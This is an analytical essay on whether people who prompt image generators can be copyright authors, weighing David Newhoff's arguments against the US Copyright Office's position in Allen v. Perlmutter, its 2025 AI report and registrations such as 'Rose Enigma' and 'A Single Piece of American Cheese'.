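In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing*, a 1903 case about circus posters, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that personality shows itself even in handwriting, and that a very modest work of art contains something that belongs to one person alone. Learned Hand applied this to photographs in 1921, in a case about a directory of jewellers' trademarks. No photograph, "however simple", could escape the personal influence of its author, he wrote, and no two would be absolutely alike. (Newhoff calls both men Justices, but Hand was then a trial judge in New York and never sat on the Supreme Court.)

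Newhoff credits this idea, which he says some might call "metaphysical", with shaping today's requirement of a modicum of originality. He applies it to AI by asking what a person would have to do for a generated image to contain even a little of their personality. His example is Lynn Goldsmith's portrait of Prince, which shows little more than a head against a white background. Copyright protects the portrait but not a picture of Prince that somebody requests from an image generator.

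He also considers an argument that would rule out every user as an author. The system has trained on the work of millions of artists, so perhaps its output only rearranges their personalities and can't express the user's. AI developers answer that human artists learn from other people's work too. Newhoff calls this "true but irrelevant" because what artists have seen shapes their own personality and, through it, their work, while the user's experience doesn't shape the output in this way, or at least not the first output. He considers a prompt for something "in the style of" a named artist worse, because it deliberately invokes another person's personality. He still allows that someone who begins with a highly original conception and uses the system extensively to express it might be an author.

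The personality test suits drawing and photography because the maker's movements or choices leave traces in the result, which may not happen with a generator. Hand treated the uniqueness of each photograph as a sign of personal influence. But one person can type the same prompt into Midjourney twice and get two different pictures, because the system starts from different random numbers. The test identifies what the first mermaids lack, but it doesn't give a court a way to recognise personality in the hundredth version.

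### Does a snapshot undermine the demand for control?

Newhoff suspects that the Office is "too intensely focused on 'control'", because copyright protects an amateur's snapshot even when software sets the shutter speed and aperture. Lindberg makes the same comparison, saying that even prosaic photos have enough human input for copyright. The legal scholar Danny Friedmann accuses the Office of holding AI images to a "towering standard" while applying a much more permissive one to human-authored works.

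This seems right as a description of practice. The Office doesn't ask holidaymakers what they decided before they pressed the button, and some decided very little. Snapshots are also a good answer to Kasunic's argument about prediction, because a street photographer can't know who is about to walk into the frame but still owns the copyright in the picture.

It doesn't follow that a prompt is enough. The person with the phone chose where to stand, where to point it and when to press the button, and each choice determined details of the picture, even though the phone set the exposure. The prompt "cute purple dinosaur" determines no details of that kind. The copyright in a snapshot can also be very thin. As Newhoff said on the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast, anybody can photograph Prince's face and nobody can copyright it. Thin protection might suit some prompted images too, but it would still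 have to cover something a person contributed.

The difference in treatment is easier to defend as a rule about proof. An ordinary camera takes few pictures unless somebody points it, so the presumption that a photograph has an author will rarely be wrong. The same presumption would often be wrong for an image generator, since three words are enough to get a finished picture. The Office could fairly ask Kashtanova for evidence that it doesn't demand from photographers, but it should then have weighed that evidence image by image. Kasunic instead rejected pictures on the ground that users can't predict what Midjourney will do, whether a picture had taken one round of prompting or hundreds.

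## How much human control makes an author

Jason Allen won the Colorado State Fair's fine arts competition in 2022 with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture he generated with Midjourney. The win outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. Allen says he made the picture, whereas Thaler told the Copyright Office that no human made his. Allen's lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, therefore raises the question of how much a person has to do to be an author, which the judges in Thaler's case did not have to answer.

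Allen applied for registration on 21 September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The picture was already national news, and an examiner asked what he had typed into Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen refused to disclose his prompts because doing so might be like "explaining a magic trick". He described only their general features, such as subject, tone, composition, use of colour and era.

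He disclosed more about the procedure. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney generated a grid of four pictures each time. He picked one, had Midjourney produce four variations of it, and chose one of those. Then he enlarged it, corrected details and flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

The examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" with his edits and was open to registering them if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. Allen wanted to register the whole image. The Office refused, then rejected two requests for reconsideration, and he sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024. On 25 August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office asked for the same in January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy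 the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending in late May 2026.

A ruling might settle less than either side hopes. The judge has to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful based on the evidence the Office had, which doesn't include the prompts. The Office also argues that, even if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration.

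### Why Newhoff finds Allen's claim compelling

Newhoff discussed the case on The Illusion of More soon after Allen sued. He finds Allen's argument "compelling" because, unlike Thaler, Allen doesn't ask the court to abandon the human authorship requirement. Allen instead argues, in Newhoff's words, that the picture clears the bar for originality "with room to spare".

Newhoff quotes a passage from Allen's court papers that he says "could almost be a contemporary version of Sarony's brief". In it, Allen first imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets. He then "selected the colors, the style, and the era", arranged the elements to show the women singing opera, and "set the stage in a grand theater" with a large circular window. Sarony's lawyers had likewise credited him with selecting and arranging the costume and draperies.

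Sarony's and Allen's work can be described with similar verbs, but the facts are less alike. When Sarony arranged a drapery, he decided how it would hang in the photograph. Allen arranged his elements by naming them, and the Office points out that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or where the light came from. A trial court had also found Sarony's account to be true, whereas Allen has withheld his prompts, which are the best evidence for his account. Newhoff mentions neither the withheld prompts nor the offer of a narrower registration. The prompts should matter to him, since he insists elsewhere in the post that authorship can no longer be inferred from how a picture looks.

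Allen compares his 624 rounds of prompting to a film director's repeated takes, citing a record of 148 takes for a scene with dialogue. Newhoff calls the comparison reasonable but warns that the court may disregard Allen's complaints that the process was "tedious, complicated, and frustrating", because effort doesn't earn copyright. The more than 110 hours that Allen estimates he spent, according to BluPrint, don't earn it either. BluPrint also quotes a more useful passage from the lawsuit, in which Allen "noted the results produced by each word and its placement within the prompt". If that is true, he was learning to steer the system and not just waiting for a lucky result.

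Newhoff's contrast between Allen and Thaler has since become less sharp. Allen's current lawyer also represents Thaler, and the Office quotes a footnote in the 2025 motion that appears to deny that the Copyright Act requires a human author. But Allen still mainly argues that his picture "has a clear human author", which is why Newhoff took him seriously.

### The cat in the robe

Four months after Allen sued, the U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). It concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then generally available. In its view, a prompt is an instruction that conveys an idea, and the system determines how to express it.

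To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also called for fog, "highly detailed wood" and several kinds of lighting. Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe but left out the wood. It also supplied every detail the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and it gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

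The test shows that a user who types one fairly long prompt leaves most of the picture to the system. It shows less about someone in Allen's position. Much of the prompt was stock phrases about image quality that did not describe the cat, and the Office did not report asking Gemini to remove the hand. Newhoff's hypothetical user, who keeps changing the image until it matches what she has in mind, would have asked for that first.

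The Copyright Office argued that a user who revises a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives them more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. It said the final picture reflects the user's "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". Daniel Gervais, a law professor, had made a similar point in comments to the Office. He said that if he goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one, that doesn't make him its author.

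The dice comparison fits a user who re-enters the same prompt better than one who changes it. Adding "Victorian" makes Victorian dresses more likely, which is closer to loading the dice. In its brief against Allen, the Office says nothing indicates that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true of Midjourney, but Allen could remember the earlier results and says he used them to write better prompts.

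The Office's better argument is that even if Allen's prompts made Victorian dresses almost certain to appear, "Victorian dresses" is still an idea, and Midjourney designed the dresses. The Office relies on cases about people who hired others to make things. In one, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but a court held that these were only ideas and did not make the charity a joint author. In another, a man gave a printer several maps and exact instructions for combining them. He could be the author because the printer's work was "rote or mechanical transcription". The Office thinks someone who prompts an image generator is more like the charity than the mapmaker.

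The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person is the author if their instructions are so detailed that the output reflects their own original conception. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court similarly held that a man who had used more than 150 prompts, and then made further adjustments, was the author of an image generated with Stable Diffusion. The Office replies that even a highly detailed prompt doesn't control how the system uses the details. In Allen's case, it cites the warning in Midjourney's instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

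That reply depends on the system. The Office accepted in 2025 that better technology might call for a different conclusion, but warned that systems that rewrite their users' prompts could reduce control. In a footnote to its brief against Allen, the Office set aside newer models, released in early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A user of such a model might keep the cat and replace the hand, much as Newhoff's studio photographer changes a prop between shots. A win for the Office in Allen's case, which concerns a 2022 version of Midjourney, would not settle that user's claim.

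### Does the Office ask for too much control?

Newhoff argues from snapshots that the Office is too focused on control, but he overstates what it now asks for when he describes this as control of "every aspect of a work". In the 2025 report, the Office accepted that a nature photographer can own a picture taken by a stationary camera without controlling which animal walks past, because the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. It said the issue was how much control the human had, "rather than the predictability of the outcome". This is an improvement on its decision about *Zarya of the Dawn*, which relied heavily on unpredictability.

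Newhoff also notes that the law treats selection and arrangement as authorship. The Copyright Office agrees, but it doesn't think picking one picture from a grid counts. Allen nearly concedes this when he says in his motion that choosing a shell on the beach may not make somebody its owner. He needs to show that he arranged elements within the picture, which again depends on what his prompts contained.

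### What the Office does accept

The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. One of them was Kashtanova's "Rose Enigma". Kashtanova drew a face-like mask with roses growing out of it, then gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The registration covers only the human drawing that is still "clearly perceptible" in the output, and excludes the realistic lips, lighting and shadows.

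The Copyright Office refused to register "Suryast", an image the applicant made by having an AI system redo their own photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office found that the output did not clearly show the original photograph.

People can also earn copyright by modifying what a system generates or arranging it creatively. Some programs let users mark part of an image and regenerate only that part, and the Office says this can give them control over where individual elements go. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke, used this technique repeatedly to make "A Single Piece of American Cheese". The Office registered it in early 2025 for his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

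Keirsey's picture makes the line between prompting and arranging look rather thin. He too had a machine generate the pieces, and none of them has copyright by itself. But he could keep the parts he liked and choose where to make the next change, while Allen, according to the Office, had to accept or reject a whole picture each time. This is a more convincing distinction than the number of prompts. Newhoff's comparison with a studio photographer therefore suits Keirsey better than Allen.

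### Newhoff's response to the 2025 report

Newhoff reviewed the Copyright Office's conclusions a week after it published them, in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*. He calls them "sound guidance for the moment" and particularly welcomes the assurance that creators don't lose any protection by using AI as an assistant. A photographer who corrects colours with AI, or a writer who uses it to check grammar, doesn't have to disclaim anything. He thinks a writer who copies whole paragraphs suggested by AI has probably gone beyond assistance, but he would let courts decide where assistance ends.

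Newhoff is more guarded about prompts. He explains the dice argument without endorsing it and says "we shall see" whether the courts agree. He points to Allen's claim that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had already conceived. However Allen's case ends, Newhoff expects judges to keep deciding such disputes case by case. He notes that US law still has no clear definition of "publication", though publishing is centuries old.

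In this post, Newhoff emphasizes that protecting all AI-generated material by default would be unacceptable while "AI slop" floods the market. He doesn't repeat his complaint from a few months earlier that the Office is too focused on control, or his view that Allen's case is compelling. His emphasis has changed more than his position, since he had never supported blanket protection and doesn't withdraw anything he said about Allen.

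Newhoff does move closer to the Office on registration. In 2024, he thought it was enough for an applicant to say whether AI had been used, and perhaps how. He now advises creators to claim what they made themselves and disclaim what AI generated, and says he would do the same if he let AI write part of a text. This goes further than disclosure, because an applicant who discloses the use of AI can still claim the whole picture. The Office refused Allen's application because he would not disclaim the AI-generated part. Newhoff also says that an innocent mistake on the form won't void a registration, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Unicolors v. H&M*.

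### Who should catch false claims?

Newhoff would let the courts decide whether a copyright is "broad" or "thin", which they do by asking whether the alleged copy is too similar to the protected parts of the original. The Office answers that the Copyright Act requires it to refuse material that copyright doesn't cover. It can do this without measuring how thin a copyright is, and it says a disclaimer can be as short as "some preexisting material", so the two approaches differ little in practice for honest applicants.

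Dishonest applicants are a harder problem for Newhoff. He considers the argument that authorless pictures are harmless because, like most phone photos, nobody will ever register them or sue over them. He accepts this in principle but expects "chicanery" in practice, including automated mass claims, and cites Michael Smith as a precedent. As he admits, the criminal case over Smith's AI-generated music was not really a copyright matter. Prosecutors accused Smith of using bots to play the songs, so the alleged lie was about who was listening, not who wrote the music. The case shows that cheap AI output can make an old fraud much bigger, but not that courts would award money for false claims of authorship.

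The danger he describes is also an argument for a stricter Copyright Office. American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue, so the Office can question applicants before a false claim reaches a defendant. If it asked only whether they had used AI, it would rely on the honesty of the people Newhoff expects to lie. Disclaimers rely on honesty too, but they record what an applicant has given up, which makes a later claim to the whole picture easier to challenge.

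### Authorship and training

Newhoff insists that none of this excuses the way developers trained their systems. Even if Allen is the author of his picture, Midjourney's copying of other artists' work without permission isn't necessarily fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Developers argue that they are giving authors a new tool. Newhoff allows that this might make a system "slightly transformative", meaning it puts the copied works to a somewhat new purpose, but he says precedent requires more. He also thinks most of these products are toys for consumers, citing the music generators Suno and Udio, whose companies he says hope to sell subscriptions as an alternative to listening to artists' recordings. He is right to separate authorship from fair use, since one concerns what a user contributed and the other what a company copied. But he acknowledges that the two are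 connected, because the developers' claim to be making tools for authors is stronger if more of their users turn out to be authors.
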